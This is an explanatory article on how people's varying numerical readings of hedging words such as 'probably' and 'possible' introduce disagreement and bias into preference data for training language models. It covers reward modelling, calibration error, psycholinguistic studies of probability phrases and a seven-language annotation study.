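# How differing human readings of hedging words affect preference data

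## What hedges, preference data and calibration are

Companies train language models partly on human judgements. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Many answers contain a hedge, which is a word or phrase that marks a statement as less than certain, such as "probably" or "it's possible that". Readers attach different probabilities to the same hedge, so two people can mark the same pair of answers differently even when they agree on every fact.

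Suppose two annotators (people whom a company pays to judge answers), Ruth and Daniel, compare two answers to the question of where Christopher Columbus was born: "Columbus was born in Genoa" and "Columbus was probably born in Genoa". Both know that most historians favour Genoa and that a few do not, and both would put the chance at about 85%. Each wants the answer whose confidence is closest to that figure, and each reads the unhedged answer as a claim of certainty. Ruth reads "probably" as 85%, so she chooses the hedged answer. Daniel reads it as 55%, which makes the hedged answer 30 points too low and the unhedged one only 15 points too high, so he chooses the unhedged answer. The training data now contains two contradictory labels, with no record that Ruth and Daniel disagreed only about the meaning of "probably".

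### Hedges, strengtheners and plain statements

Linguists class "probably" as an epistemic marker, an expression that signals how committed a speaker is to a claim. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) divide these markers into weakeners and strengtheners. A weakener is a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" in answer to a question about the capital of Mauritania. A strengthener marks a claim as certain, as in "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott". A plain statement, "It's Nouakchott", has neither. "I'm fairly sure" expresses confidence but also qualifies it, and Zhou and colleagues put such markers in a separate class, weakened strengtheners.

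Some hedges give a number ("I estimate a 30% chance") and leave little to interpret, while hedges in words leave the reader to infer the number. A person's reading of a phrase is the probability, or range of probabilities, they take it to convey. The spread of readings is how much readings of one phrase vary, either between people or for one person over time. Ruth's and Daniel's readings of "probably" differ by 30 percentage points. They are invented, but psychologists have measured gaps of this kind between real people for decades.

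### From a pair of answers to a trained model

To build a preference dataset, a developer has a model write two answers to a prompt and asks an annotator to compare them, often on a scale. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. The team that used the eight-point scale, like others, reduced each rating to a binary label for training, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The two answers and their label make up a preference pair. A slight preference for a hedged answer is therefore recorded in the same way as a strong one. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer isn't necessarily correct, because both answers may be wrong and the annotator picks the less bad one.

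A preference label records which answer a person chose, but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as the textbook, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update", adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The participant preferred the cautious answer. But Zuma had left office in 2018, so the participant might have chosen that answer for its caution, or for the right name in spite of the caution, and one pair is not enough to tell which.

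A reward model turns many such labels into scores. Developers usually make one out of a language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

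Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%; if it leads by two, the chance is 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula, which in practice means minimising the loss −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so pairs that the model ranks firmly the wrong way round have the most influence on the fit. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so a hedged answer's score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

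The formula has one r for everybody. As Liu and colleagues observe, this amounts to assuming that all annotators share the same preference mechanism. Ruth and Daniel don't, and if the dataset holds one label from each, the best fit gives their two answers equal scores, as though both annotators had been indifferent. Some researchers multiply the difference in scores by a reliability parameter for each annotator. That is a sensible way to handle carelessness, but Daniel is not careless. A positive multiplier can make his choices look more or less random, but it can't reverse the order of the two answers.

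The reward model then stands in for the annotators. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Because the scores are imperfect, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

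In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the language model in training and π_ref is the starting model. D_KL measures how far the two models' answers diverge, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

A mild majority among annotators can therefore become a strong habit in the model, and how strong depends on τ, a setting unrelated to hedging. Suppose 62% of annotators prefer the plain wording of an answer to the hedged wording, and the starting model uses the two equally often. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain wording scores half a point higher. With τ at 1, the trained model hedges in 38% of cases, which matches the annotators' split. With τ at 0.25, it hedges in 12%. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the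 language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it uses the same formula and penalty.

Human labels are no longer the only source of feedback in training. In many training runs, another language model compares the responses (AI feedback), or a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs (verifiable rewards). In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert puts the cost of a human label at a dollar or more and that of an AI label at under a cent, but still reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also describes human feedback as central to the later stages of training. Automatic checks are of limited help with hedges. A checker that only compares a final answer with the known one, for example, gives "12" and "probably 12" the same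 mark.

### Calibration, in numbers and in words

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove correct. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 40% chance, 40% of them happen. Calibration is different from accuracy, which *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with a classifier that always outputs the overall average. Similarly, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

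The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds in each bin the absolute gap between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For bins b, with n_b of the n answers in bin b:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\big|$$

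Take a model that gives 100 answers, each with a percentage attached.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 20 | 16 (80%) | 20 points | 4 points |

The expected calibration error is 9 points, or 0.09. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), the weighting compensates for bins of unequal size, so that a bin with two answers counts less than one with fifty. The calculation uses absolute gaps because signed gaps can cancel out. In the example, average confidence (78%) is close to overall accuracy (77%) only because overconfidence at 90% nearly offsets underconfidence at 60%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of calibration in language models, therefore includes both the signed gap, which shows the direction of the error, and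 the expected calibration error, which shows its size. It also notes that the expected calibration error depends on the number of bins chosen.

All of this requires a percentage to sort answers by, and "probably" does not specify one. Suppose a model attaches "probably" to 100 answers and 85 of them are right. The calibration error is zero if the word means 85%, as Ruth reads it, but 30 points if it means 55%, as Daniel reads it. No success rate would make the word calibrated for both of them. If 70 answers had been right, for example, the model would have been 15 points overconfident on Ruth's reading and 15 points underconfident on Daniel's.

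Linguistic calibration is the calibration of confidence expressed in words, as a reader understands them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact definition. A reader reads a model's text, later meets a related question, and forecasts a probability for each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the forecasts are calibrated. The definition therefore applies the ordinary calibration test to the reader's probabilities and doesn't depend on what the words mean in general. This seems right, but it means that a claim that a model is linguistically calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the reader.

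### Why annotators differ over a hedged answer

Ruth and Daniel disagreed because they read the hedge differently. Two other causes could have produced exactly the same pair of labels.

Ruth and Daniel might value caution differently. Suppose both read "probably" as 85% and both believe 85%. Ruth still chooses the hedged answer because it is more exact. Daniel agrees that it is, but chooses the plain one because he thinks someone who asks where Columbus was born wants a place rather than a review of the scholarship. Or they might hold different beliefs about the fact. Suppose both again read "probably" as 85% and care only about exactness, but Daniel is 97% sure of Genoa. For him, the plain answer is now 3 points off and the hedged one is 12 points off, so he chooses the plain one.

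The same preference label can reflect a difference in belief, in values or in how annotators read a hedge, and these differences call for very different remedies. A reference source might settle a difference in belief. A difference in values may be something a developer should preserve, for instance by letting users choose how cautious a model sounds. Neither step helps when annotators read the hedge differently, so the developer has to change the wording or ask them what they took it to mean. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar line for the instructions that annotators receive. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, another actionable. They argue that personalised models may be appropriate where annotators really differ in values, but that the developer should repair the question where annotators interpret the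 criterion differently. The argument appears to apply to hedges too, although the ambiguous word is then in the answer rather than the instructions.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks cannot detect differences in how annotators read a hedge, because each person applies a private interpretation quite reliably. Such a check might show annotators the same pair twice and discard those who change their minds. Daniel always reads "probably" as 55%, so he will choose the plain answer both times and pass. The label alone is not enough to separate the three causes. At a minimum, someone has to ask annotators how likely they think the claim is and what probability the hedge conveys to them.

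### Bias and variance

Bias in the labels here means that annotators share a tendency to penalize hedges. Variance means that annotators disagree about what hedges mean, or that one annotator's reading of them changes from day to day.

If a hundred annotators all read "probably" as 55%, as Daniel does, and choose the plain answer about Columbus, they agree perfectly and the reward model learns to penalize the hedge. The labels are biased but have no variance, so anyone who judged the dataset by annotator agreement would think it excellent. A shared dislike of caution would give the same result. If fifty of the annotators were like Ruth instead, the labels would split evenly. Agreement would be as low as possible, but the hedge would carry no net penalty on this pair.

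Collecting more labels reduces variance but not bias. In the mixed office, extra annotators measure the even split more precisely, though the resulting score still describes neither group. In the office of Daniels, extra annotators only make the penalty on hedges more certain. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. The rule fails for human data on hedging if annotators share a distaste for hedges. Bias and variance are also not always as separate as they are in the two offices. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that, in ratings of harmfulness, the less consistent annotators also lean in one direction, in which case averaging over more of them does not cancel the error.

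## How differently people read the same hedge: a study of 94 readers and its forerunners

Ruth and Daniel read "probably" 30 percentage points apart. Most real pairs of readers differ by less, but some differ by about that much. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and 94 native English speakers in the United States interpret such words. The human answers are useful in their own right because the researchers took care to keep people's beliefs about the facts from influencing them.

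### Fourteen phrases in steps of five

Each question showed a sentence such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Participants then gave the probability, from Maria's point of view, that the statement was true, choosing a multiple of 5 from 0 to 100. All 60 statements concerned things a stranger can't check, such as whether somebody's cousin has a vegetable garden. Participants had no views of their own about Maria's boss, and the question didn't ask whether they liked cautious wording, so differences between their answers mostly reflect how they read the hedge.

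The 14 phrases ranged from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain" and included "doubtful", "possible", "uncertain" and "probable". Each participant judged two sentences for each phrase, 28 in all, giving 188 answers per phrase. The researchers recruited 100 people, but lost one response to a technical fault and dropped five people whose answers had almost no relation to the group's overall ranking of the phrases (a rank correlation below 0.2). This lenient threshold probably excluded careless participants more than people with unusual readings.

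To express how far people agree, Belem and colleagues use a score called proportional agreement. If P(k|u) is the share of answers to phrase u that equal k, anyone who answers k scores P(k|u). Suppose that 30% of answers for "likely" were 75, 25% were 80, 20% were 70, 15% were 65 and 10% were 85. A person who answers 75 scores 30, and a person who answers 85 scores 10. The score is the chance of matching an answer drawn at random from the group. Its average over everybody is the sum of the squared shares:

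$$\sum_k P(k\mid u)^2$$

In the example this comes to 22.5. Nobody can do better than the most common answer, which scores 30.

In the real data, individuals scored 17.6 on average across the 14 phrases, and the most common answers scored 27.6. Someone who always picked the most popular number would therefore match a randomly drawn answer only about 28% of the time. Picking at random from the 21 options would give a match 4.8% of the time, so the participants agreed far more often than they would have by guessing. They agreed about as often as they would have if every phrase had six equally popular answers and each person had picked one at random.

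Exact matching is a harsh test, though, because an answer of 80 counts as a miss against 75 just as 10 does. The study's other measure, mean absolute error, is the gap between a person's average answer for a phrase and the whole group's average, averaged over the phrases. For individuals it was 8.91 points, against roughly 25 for random answers. If these deviations follow a normal curve, two readers drawn at random differ by about 13 points on average, and about one pair in seventeen is as far apart as Ruth and Daniel. That proportion must vary from phrase to phrase, because people nearly agree on some of the phrases averaged into the 8.91 and differ more on others.

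The researchers gave 89 other people the same task with statements they could check, such as "the Mona Lisa is a famous painting by Tintoretto". The average individual score fell from 17.6 to 16.7 and the error rose to 9.35 points. People can evidently keep a speaker's confidence fairly separate from their own knowledge when instructed to, but annotators comparing two answers usually get no such instruction.

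### The order is stable, the numbers are not

The most common answers rose steadily from the weakest phrases to the strongest, as they had in earlier studies. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) collected average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others, and found that most averages varied only modestly between studies. Belem and colleagues call this population-level agreement. The term is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that individuals agree with each other.

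The order of the phrases stays steady even though individuals differ, for two reasons. First, averaging evens out individual differences. An average error of 8.91 points implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between people, so the average of 94 people is uncertain by only a little over one point. Phrases whose averages lie five points apart will therefore come out in the same order in nearly every repetition. Second, people largely agree on the order. Suppose one reader takes "possible", "likely" and "very likely" to mean 40%, 60% and 75%, and another takes them to mean 55%, 80% and 95%. They rank the phrases identically, even though the second reader's "likely" is stronger than the first reader's "very likely".

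A much larger survey, *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (Willems, Albers and Smeets, 2019), collected readings of 29 phrases from 881 people. Each phrase had appeared at least 100 times in the headlines of a popular Dutch news site. Participants saw each phrase in one of twelve everyday sentences ("It is likely that this hotel is fully booked") and gave the probability of the event on a slider from 0 to 100%. For most phrases the answers covered 30 to 40 points, and no phrase reliably meant 50%. Answers for the Dutch counterpart of "probable" ranged from 40% to 95%. Answers stayed within about 15 points only for extreme words such as "always" and "impossible".

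The sample included 226 people who were statisticians or did statistical analyses at least monthly, and their readings were spread about as widely as everyone else's. The two groups' averages differed by no more than four points for any phrase. The other participants were recruited through Twitter and many were highly educated, so the general population may well vary more. The spread is also not limited to studies that use sliders. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) reports consistent results for 18 phrases from three methods, in which participants gave a best number, gave a range of acceptable numbers, or chose the phrases that suited a given number.

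### One person's reading as a curve

A reader who answers 75% for "likely" may think that 65% or 85% fits almost as well, but a single number doesn't show this. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, replaced the number with a curve called a membership function. It gives each probability a value from 0 (the phrase doesn't describe it at all) to 1 (the phrase describes it perfectly). The curve for "tossup" usually has a narrow peak at 50%, while the curves for most hedges are broad. A membership function differs from a probability distribution in that its values needn't add up to 1, so several probabilities can each have a value of 1.

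Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, repeated the procedure with 20 graduate students. For "probable", the computer displayed the word above two discs, each with a yellow and a red sector, and the student imagined spinning a pointer on each. The chance of landing on yellow was 50, 59, 68, 77, 86 or 95%, but the student saw only the size of the yellow sector, not the number. Using a joystick, the student moved an arrow towards the disc that "probable" described better, and moved it further the bigger the difference seemed. Six discs make 15 pairs, so "probable" took 15 judgements.

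To turn the judgements into a curve, the researchers converted each arrow position into a difference and averaged the differences for each disc. When disc i is compared with disc j, the arrow's position R(i,j) runs from 0 (all the way towards j) to 1 (all the way towards i), with 0.5 in the middle, and the difference is D(i,j) = 2R(i,j) − 1. For example, with only three discs, a student might put the arrow at 0.9 for 77% against 50%, at 0.7 for 77% against 95%, and at 0.7 for 95% against 50%.

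| Disc | Against 50% | Against 77% | Against 95% | Average | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 77% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1. To this student, 77% is the best example of "probable" and 95% is a middling one. Because of the rescaling, the 0 for 50% means only that 50% fits worst of the three.

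There is more than one way to get back from the curve to a single number. One can take the peak, which is 77% here. Or one can average the probabilities, weighting each by its membership μ(p):

$$W = \frac{\sum_p p\,\mu(p)}{\sum_p \mu(p)} = \frac{50 \times 0 + 77 \times 1 + 95 \times 0.5}{1.5} = 83\%$$

These are both reasonable summaries of one student's reading of one word, and they differ by six points.

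Wallsten and colleagues tested the curves by using them to predict a different kind of judgement, in which people saw one probability and said which of two phrases described it better. The predictions held up. They also asked people for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could stand for. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that the median range was about 10 points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". For some hedges, then, one person's range is wider than the usual distance between two people's best guesses.

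People's curves also differ in shape. In a 1990 experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" had a single peak and 25% fell steadily. For people with a falling curve, "unlikely" fits better as the probability gets lower. A person whose curve peaks at, say, 20% will feel that "unlikely" is too weak for a 1% chance. A survey that asks for one number can miss this disagreement.

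### Why "possible" splits readers

Mosteller and Youtz found steady averages, except for "possible". Willems and colleagues summarise their data as showing that some respondents took the word literally, to cover anything from 0% to 100%, while others associated it with rare events, as in "barely possible". This would explain why single-number answers fall into two clusters. A literal reader who has to pick one number has few better choices than the midpoint, and a reader who thinks of "barely possible" gives a low figure. The Dutch answers fit this account fairly well, with a peak at 50% and a long tail on the low side.

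Rapoport and colleagues measured each student by two methods. Of the 40 curves for "possible", 22 had a single peak, six rose, three fell and nine had no sensible shape. For "probable" and "likely" together, only one curve in 40 had no sensible shape.

The low readings may partly come from how speakers use "possible". In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova described laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours and asked which duration is "certain" and which is "possible". Speakers matched "certain" with low values and "possible" with high or maximum ones, which few batteries reach. Someone who often hears "possible" used for the best case has good reason to read it as a small chance.

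The average reading is a poor summary of a word like "possible". If half the readers take it to mean 50% and half 10%, the average is 30%, although no reader takes it to mean that.

### What shifts a reading

Annotators always read hedges in context, but context does not make readers agree more. In *Verbal probabilities*, Brun and Teigen (1988) had students translate phrases into numbers with and without a specific context, and for most phrases the students differed more when there was one. This is evidence against a common argument in the field, that people who see a bare phrase each invent a context for it and so appear to disagree more than they really do. Wallsten and Budescu think that people interpret the same context differently, and that this changes how they interpret the phrase. Brun and Teigen also asked physicians for a range that would contain 90% of their colleagues' readings.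 On average, the ranges contained less than 65%. An annotator who similarly overestimates how closely others share their reading has no reason to suspect or report a misunderstanding.

Base rates are a well-established cause of shifts in how people read a hedge. The base rate is how common an event is before anyone says anything about the particular case. "Likely" suggests a higher probability in a forecast of June rain for Manchester than in one for Barcelona, because readers already expect more rain in Manchester. Professional rules give "chance" a fixed meaning in rain forecasts, but Wallsten and Budescu report that weather forecasters' reading of the word varied with the base rate outside weather. On average, they took it to mean 39% when it described a common event (that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken) and 18% when it described a rare one (life-threatening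 effects from a flu shot).

Some of this effect may reflect what participants believed rather than how they read the hedge. Willems and colleagues, for instance, asked for the probability that the hotel was full, not the probability the speaker had in mind, so a participant could reasonably mix the two. Even so, the effect makes it harder to separate the causes behind a preference label. If Daniel finds it less plausible than Ruth does that Columbus was Genoese, he may also read "probably" as a lower number when it qualifies that claim. Asking both of them about the fact and the hedge would then show two differences, even though the difference in belief produced the difference in reading.

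Several studies have also found that people read a phrase as a higher probability when it describes a more severe medical condition, although one study of cancer patients found no such difference between death and illness as side effects of a transfusion. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, suspected that politeness was responsible, since speakers often hedge to soften bad news and not because they are unsure. For example, a person who says "your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you" has little doubt that it is the reason.

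They asked people in France to imagine a family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and likewise from deafness. About 4% of the population developed each condition in a year, so base rates could not explain a difference between the two readings. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then said whether the doctor was unsure or being tactful. The ratings form a curve called a membership function, and the percentages in the table are the average peaks of these curves. The analysis covers the 810 people who considered deafness the worse news.

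| How participants understood "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| The doctor was being tactful | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

In the rows that separate the two interpretations, the peaks barely differ between conditions. The overall gap of eight points arises because 60% of participants thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, while only 17% thought so about insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both, the peaks were 57% and 56%. The explanation fits well, but participants chose between "unsure" and "tactful" after rating the probabilities, so some may have chosen whichever made sense of a high rating they had already given. The severity effect is also small compared with the variation between people, which had a standard deviation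 of about 33 points in both conditions.

People also hedge out of tact outside clinics. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a count of American English conversation in which 39% of probability terms served to manage feelings. An annotator who reads "you might be misinformed" has to guess whether the speaker is unsure or being polite.

Phrases also differ in direction. Teigen and Brun (2003), in *Verbal probabilities*, divide them into positive phrases, such as "probable" and "possible", which draw attention to the event happening, and negative phrases, which draw attention to it not happening. "It is possible that the treatment will work" is encouraging, whereas "it is not certain that the treatment will work" is a warning, even if the speaker has 60% in mind both times. Annotators might therefore prefer one hedge to another even if they would translate both into the same number.

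Direction probably affects the numbers as well. The Dutch participants mostly read "uncertain" as between 20% and 50%, although taken literally it rules out only 0% and 100%, so an event with a 90% chance is also uncertain. They read "certain" as about 100%, and the two opposites together came to around 150%. "Likely" and "unlikely" came closer to adding up to 100%, with averages of 75% and 16%. A developer can't work out how people read a negative hedge by subtracting the reading of its opposite from 100.

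### What lasts within one person

Belem and colleagues pooled each participant's two answers for a phrase, so their scores combine differences between people with changes in each person's answers. Separating the two requires repeated answers from the same people. Suppose Ruth reads "probable" as 80% once and 90% later, and Daniel reads it as 50% and then 60%. The variance of the four answers is 250. The difference between Ruth's average and Daniel's accounts for 225 of that, and the change in each person's answers accounts for the other 25.

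Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) reviewed the few studies that could compare each person's consistency with the differences between people, including Budescu and Wallsten's *Consistency in interpretation of probabilistic phrases* (1985). Each person read the phrases fairly consistently, but readings differed widely from person to person. Rapoport and colleagues found the same with membership curves. Their students repeated the whole procedure after a day or two, and the two sets of membership values had an average correlation of 0.86. A person's ranking of the phrases therefore seems to last, as do the rough position and shape of each curve. However, only 20 people took the retest, and they took it very soon after the first session, so it is weak evidence about readings months apart.

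However, one person's use of a hedge can also vary noticeably from one occasion to the next. In a 1988 experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 20 people chose their own words for 11 probabilities on several occasions and produced 111 different phrases. In about half the cases, the use of a phrase varied more within one person than between people. The participants were choosing phrases, though, and people may be more consistent when reading them.

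Wallsten and Budescu suggest how people's answers could change while their curves stay stable. They assume that people keep the whole range of probabilities a phrase covers in mind for as long as they can and narrow it, perhaps to a single point, only when a task forces them to. In their words, "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions". Choosing between two answers is an action in this sense, so an annotator whose curve for "probable" never changes could settle on 70% one morning and 85% the next, and choose differently each time.

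Momentary variation of this sort averages out over repeated labels, even from one annotator, but only other people's labels can offset a lasting personal reading like Daniel's. Base rates, severity and politeness shift many readers' interpretations in the same direction, so they can bias the labels. For example, nearly every annotator may take a hedge in an answer about a rare side effect to mean a low probability.

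## The same hedges in seven languages

People who share a language may read hedges in similar ways, so preference labels on hedged answers could lean one way in Italian and another in Japanese. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected readings of hedged answers in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin Chinese and Hindi. They asked each reader for a range of probabilities instead of a single number, so their data also show how much of the probability scale each reader thinks a phrase covers.

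### Two sliders for each answer

The researchers took multiple-choice questions from a translated general-knowledge test and had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, word the correct answers with high, moderate, low or lowest confidence. They drew 80 answers in each language, 20 per level. The English answers range from "I can say with certainty that it's b" to "I barely have any confidence in this".

Ten native speakers of each language, hired through the crowdworking site Prolific, saw the answers with their questions. For each answer, they set two sliders between 0 and 100 to mark the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to express. The researchers told them to judge only the phrasing. Six annotators were dropped as unreliable, leaving ten each for English, French, German and Italian, nine for Japanese, eight for Chinese and seven for Hindi. Together, those remaining supplied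 about 5,000 ranges.

A typical annotator took one phrase to cover roughly a quarter of the scale. The average range was 21.6 points wide in Italian, 22.6 in English, 24.3 in German and Chinese, 25.3 in French, 25.7 in Japanese and 29.0 in Hindi. These averages include both strong and weak phrases. The instructions also gave an example, 60 to 90 for "I am quite sure the answer is A", which may have nudged people towards ranges of about that width.

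A single number would not show this width or the breadth of a membership curve. Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021), in *Capturing richer information*, mention probability phrases as a case where the most complete answer is a range.

They also point out that a range can describe either a real spread of values, like the numbers on a die, or a person's uncertainty about one value, like the total of the next two dice. The sliders allow both readings. An annotator might mark 50 to 80 because the phrase covers all those probabilities, or because they assume the AI meant one figure and can't tell which. In Ellerby and colleagues' experiment, people judged real spreads well but gave ranges that were too narrow when they were unsure of a single value. Annotators who were guessing at the AI's one figure may therefore have been less certain than their sliders suggest.

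### From ranges to a curve

To summarise the ranges for a phrase, Terranova and colleagues fit a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads a total weight of 1 over the scale from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape. Its height at x is proportional to x^(α−1)(1−x)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α+β). Larger parameters make the peak narrower. If annotator i gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u, the weight inside that range is

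$$p_i = F(u_i) - F(l_i)$$

where F(x) is the weight below x. A search procedure looks for the α and β that make the sum of ln p_i over all annotators as large as possible.

Suppose Daniel gives 40 to 60 for "probably" and Ruth gives 70 to 90. Here is how three candidate curves do.

| Curve | Average | Weight in Daniel's range | Weight in Ruth's range | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 50% | 30% | 19% | −2.9 |
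| Beta(7, 4) | 64% | 33% | 34% | −2.2 |
| Beta(70, 40) | 64% | 21% | 8% | −4.1 |

Beta(2, 2) puts too much weight on low probabilities, and Beta(70, 40) puts most of its weight in the gap between the two ranges. Beta(7, 4) is close to the best fit, but it peaks at 67%, which neither Ruth nor Daniel would accept as a meaning of "probably". A Beta curve can't have two peaks in the interior of the scale, so it poorly describes a phrase that splits readers into two groups.

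When all the ranges for a phrase share some stretch, the formula favours a spike in that stretch, however wide the ranges are. For example, if Daniel gives 40 to 80 and Ruth gives 50 to 90, Beta(7, 4) scores −0.4, while Beta(70, 40), which has almost all its weight inside both ranges, scores almost 0, the maximum. A narrower curve would score even higher. The search starts from a curve based on the ranges' midpoints and widths, so it may stop before it reaches a spike, but then the result depends on where it stops.

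The paper describes no safeguard against this. The width of a fitted curve therefore mostly reflects disagreement between annotators, and the fit can discard much of the vagueness that the second slider was meant to record. This matters because Terranova and colleagues use the curves to compute language models' calibration error. *The Interval Consensus Model* (Kloft, Siepe and Heck, 2025) describes another way to combine such answers, which pools several people's ranges into one consensus range.

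### How the languages differ

Terranova and colleagues ranked the readings at each level of confidence and tested whether some languages tended to rank higher than others. Their effect size, ε², is close to 0 if language doesn't help predict a phrase's rank and 1 if it accounts for the ranking completely. The third column shows how many of the 21 possible pairs of the seven languages had a statistically significant difference.

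| Level | ε² | Pairs that differ | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.391 | 10 | Italian and Hindi above the other five |
| Low | 0.207 | 8 | Italian and Hindi above Japanese and Chinese, but below English and German |
| Moderate | 0.135 | 2 | English and Italian above Japanese |
| High | 0.363 | 8 | Japanese below the other six |

The languages differ most at the two ends of the scale. The paper reports that Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to low-certainty phrases. This holds at the lowest level, but the paper's table shows English and German higher at the next level up. The result for Japanese is more consistent. Across all 80 answers, the midpoint between the average lower and upper bounds ranged from 47% in Japanese to 58% in Italian.

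These gaps may come from the readers or from the phrases. If readers caused them, the gaps would bias each language's preference labels, since Japanese annotators, for example, would share a low reading of strong phrases. The phrases may differ because GPT-5 mini wrote separate answers in each language, so the 20 "lowest" answers in Italian are not translations of the 20 in German and may be stronger. The researchers also had a language model rewrite awkward answers, with different instructions for different languages. The Italian instructions recommend "opterei per b" ("I would go for b") as natural, and the conditional verb is a mild hedge. Before annotation, the researchers checked samples directly only in English and Italian and relied on translation back into English for the rest.

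The small number of people is also a problem. The reported p-values are consistent with a test that treats the 20 phrases at each level as independent observations, but the same seven to ten people read all the phrases in a language. If three of the ten Italians read weak hedges generously, all 20 averages rise together. In the English readings that Belem and colleagues collected, the standard deviation between people was about 11 points. With that much variation, two groups of ten drawn from the same population would typically differ by about four points on a phrase. The 11-point gap between Italian and Japanese is probably too large to be due to chance in who was recruited, but smaller gaps may be.

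Translating a fixed list of phrases solves one of these problems, but a subtle mistranslation can easily be mistaken for a cultural difference. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked 194 students and 185 park visitors in Britain and China to put numbers on the seven probability phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses in its reports. The median Chinese reading of "likely" was 50% among both students and park visitors. The middle half of the students' answers to a phrase spanned an average of 26 percentage points in China and 13 in Britain. But the panel's Chinese term for "unlikely" literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students read it as 0%. The researchers noticed the error and used a better translation in their comparisons.

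The problem of separate groups is easier to avoid, because researchers can test bilingual people in both of their languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) did this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* and found that participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English.

### Ranges that don't meet

Terranova and colleagues also checked how often annotators of the same language disagreed outright. For 89% of the 560 answers, the annotators' ranges together formed one continuous interval. The other 64 answers had a gap between ranges.

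Ranges that join without a gap are only weak evidence that annotators agree. If three annotators give 10 to 30%, 25 to 50% and 45 to 70%, their ranges leave no gap, but the lowest and highest don't overlap. Outright disagreement therefore affects at least the 11% of answers with a gap, and the true share could be much higher.

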